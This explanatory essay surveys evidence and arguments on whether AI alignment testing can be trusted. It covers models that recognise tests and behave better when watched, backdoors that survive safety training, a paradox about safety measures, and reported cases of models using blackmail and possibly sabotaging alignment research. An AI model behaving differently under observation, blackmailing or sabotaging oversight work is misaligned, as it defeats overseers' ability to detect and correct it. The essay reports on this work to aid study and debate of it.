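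Developers use tests to get feedback without waiting for a disaster. This works only if systems behave in tests as they would in real use. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then fail only 1% of tests. A developer that runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If that happened, it would calculate an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, less than a third of the true rate. If the model recognized every test, more testing would never reveal the problem.

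In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike offers evidence from Claude Opus 4.5 that this effect was small. He writes that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made the model much more likely to recognize tests. The finished model recognized them less often and was less misaligned. If test recognition had been the main reason for good scores, reducing it should have made the scores worse. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic could measure only the kinds of recognition it knew how to detect, and Leike did not claim that the result applied to other companies' models.

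Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, is more worried about future models. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He recommends examining models' internal processes, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at hiding that it is thinking about the test. Testing models on records of real use could also help, but he expects they will eventually recognize even those as tests.

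Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, planted backdoors in open models of five sizes, so that a hidden trigger would make each model misbehave. When the safety training used the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes. This was a small pilot with a deliberately planted fault, but it shows how a fault can survive training that never triggers it.

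Canale also built a toy model in which developers correct every failure they detect, so observed alignment stays at 100%. True alignment still falls because undetected deception accumulates faster than the failures they correct. The fall follows from the growth rate he chose for deception, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast.

### The climb to Armageddon

Safety measures could make a catastrophe worse even if nobody became more confident. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne develop their example of the doomed rock climber into an argument with four premises:

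1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen. (They suggest defining this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers who reject the conclusion to decide which premise is wrong.

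An invented example shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose AI passes through three stages, and a failure causes 1 unit of damage in the first, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. The table gives the expected damage if the first failure ends AI development, and if development continues regardless:

| Chance of failure at each stage | Damage if the first failure ends development | Damage if development continues |
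|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 100% | 28.0 | 105.5 |
| 25%, 25%, 100% | 58.4 | 102.8 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 25%, 25%, 25% | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5.0 | 5.6 |

If failure in the third stage is certain and the first failure ends development, halving the earlier risks doubles the expected damage. The argument is fairly robust, as the paper claims. When the third stage carries only a 50% risk, halving the risk at every stage still makes matters slightly worse, though cutting every risk to 5% makes them much better.

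If an early failure would not stop AI development, preventing it saves lives and does not cause a later disaster. The argument that preventing small failures can lead to a catastrophe is therefore strongest if a small disaster would lead people to abandon AI development or greatly slow it. Whether people would react that way is uncertain, especially if companies and states are racing.

*AI Safety* considers three kinds of reply. One is optimism, which denies that failure is certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. The paper answers that fallible people must implement any safety measure, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger might briefly get ahead, which would do more harm the later it happened. These are reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect, but they do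 not show that disaster is certain.

Holists think the argument focuses too narrowly on the first failure. They say a worse first failure might teach people more, or AI's benefits might outweigh the disaster. And if a final catastrophe is coming anyway, people might as well prevent smaller ones first. The philosophers reply that lessons may spread too slowly and that the benefits are speculative. They add that nobody can be sure of a final catastrophe, since a superintelligence might ignore humanity. This last reply makes their first premise harder to accept, although the premise requires only 10,000 deaths, not extinction.

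They add that seemingly safe AI could attract more funding, which would bring the final catastrophe sooner. This conjecture is the part of their argument that involves risk compensation by investors.

Mitigation means limiting the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. The philosophers accept ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus made by AI, but warn that mitigation can delay failures until systems are stronger. They concede that some measures both delay failures and limit their damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher and let her catch herself when she slips. An alignment method that still works on stronger systems would be more like a handle than chalk, so the argument does not count against all safety research.

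### Learning from small failures

Leike and Adrià Garriga-Alonso think developers are already learning from failures that do little harm. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso's view that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build and improve slowly during training. He admits in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that he is not fully convinced.

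Leike gives an example of this learning. After models had used blackmail and other harmful actions to pursue a goal, Anthropic created training material to discourage such behaviour. The behaviour fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Canale's pilot also offers some support. He estimated that a model ten times larger would need about three times as much computing to correct risky attitudes it expressed, and slightly less computing than the smaller model to correct false answers. Both kinds of correction therefore required less computing relative to model size as models grew. But the trend was less favourable among the larger models, and he makes no claim about the most advanced systems.

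Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, warned in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people would have to rely on untested methods on the "first critical try". Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) defines this as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Carlsmith points out that developers can learn from earlier failures and that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do so by practising in similar situations with lower stakes.

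Some of this dispute is a misunderstanding. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, his defenders say he never denied that people can learn something from small failures, but doubts that they can learn enough. One comment compares the problem to the Maginot Line, the French border defences that Germany bypassed in 1940. France fell before it could correct its mistake, whereas a police force that fails to stop a burglary can try again.

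The decisive failure could still differ in kind if, as Leike expects, people can no longer follow what superhuman systems do. He compares aligning such systems to improving a model's score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. He proposes building an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, and whose work people can still check, then using it to find out how to align stronger systems. Hubinger supports this plan but worries that the AI could sabotage the research if it is misaligned.

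Hubinger also proposes that researchers deliberately train a model to be misaligned and then test whether their methods detect and correct the problem. Because they created the fault, they know what the methods should find even if the model hides it. He suspects that the strongest evidence for the safety of future training methods will have to come from such experiments. But researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and a more capable system might fail in a way that nobody had tested.
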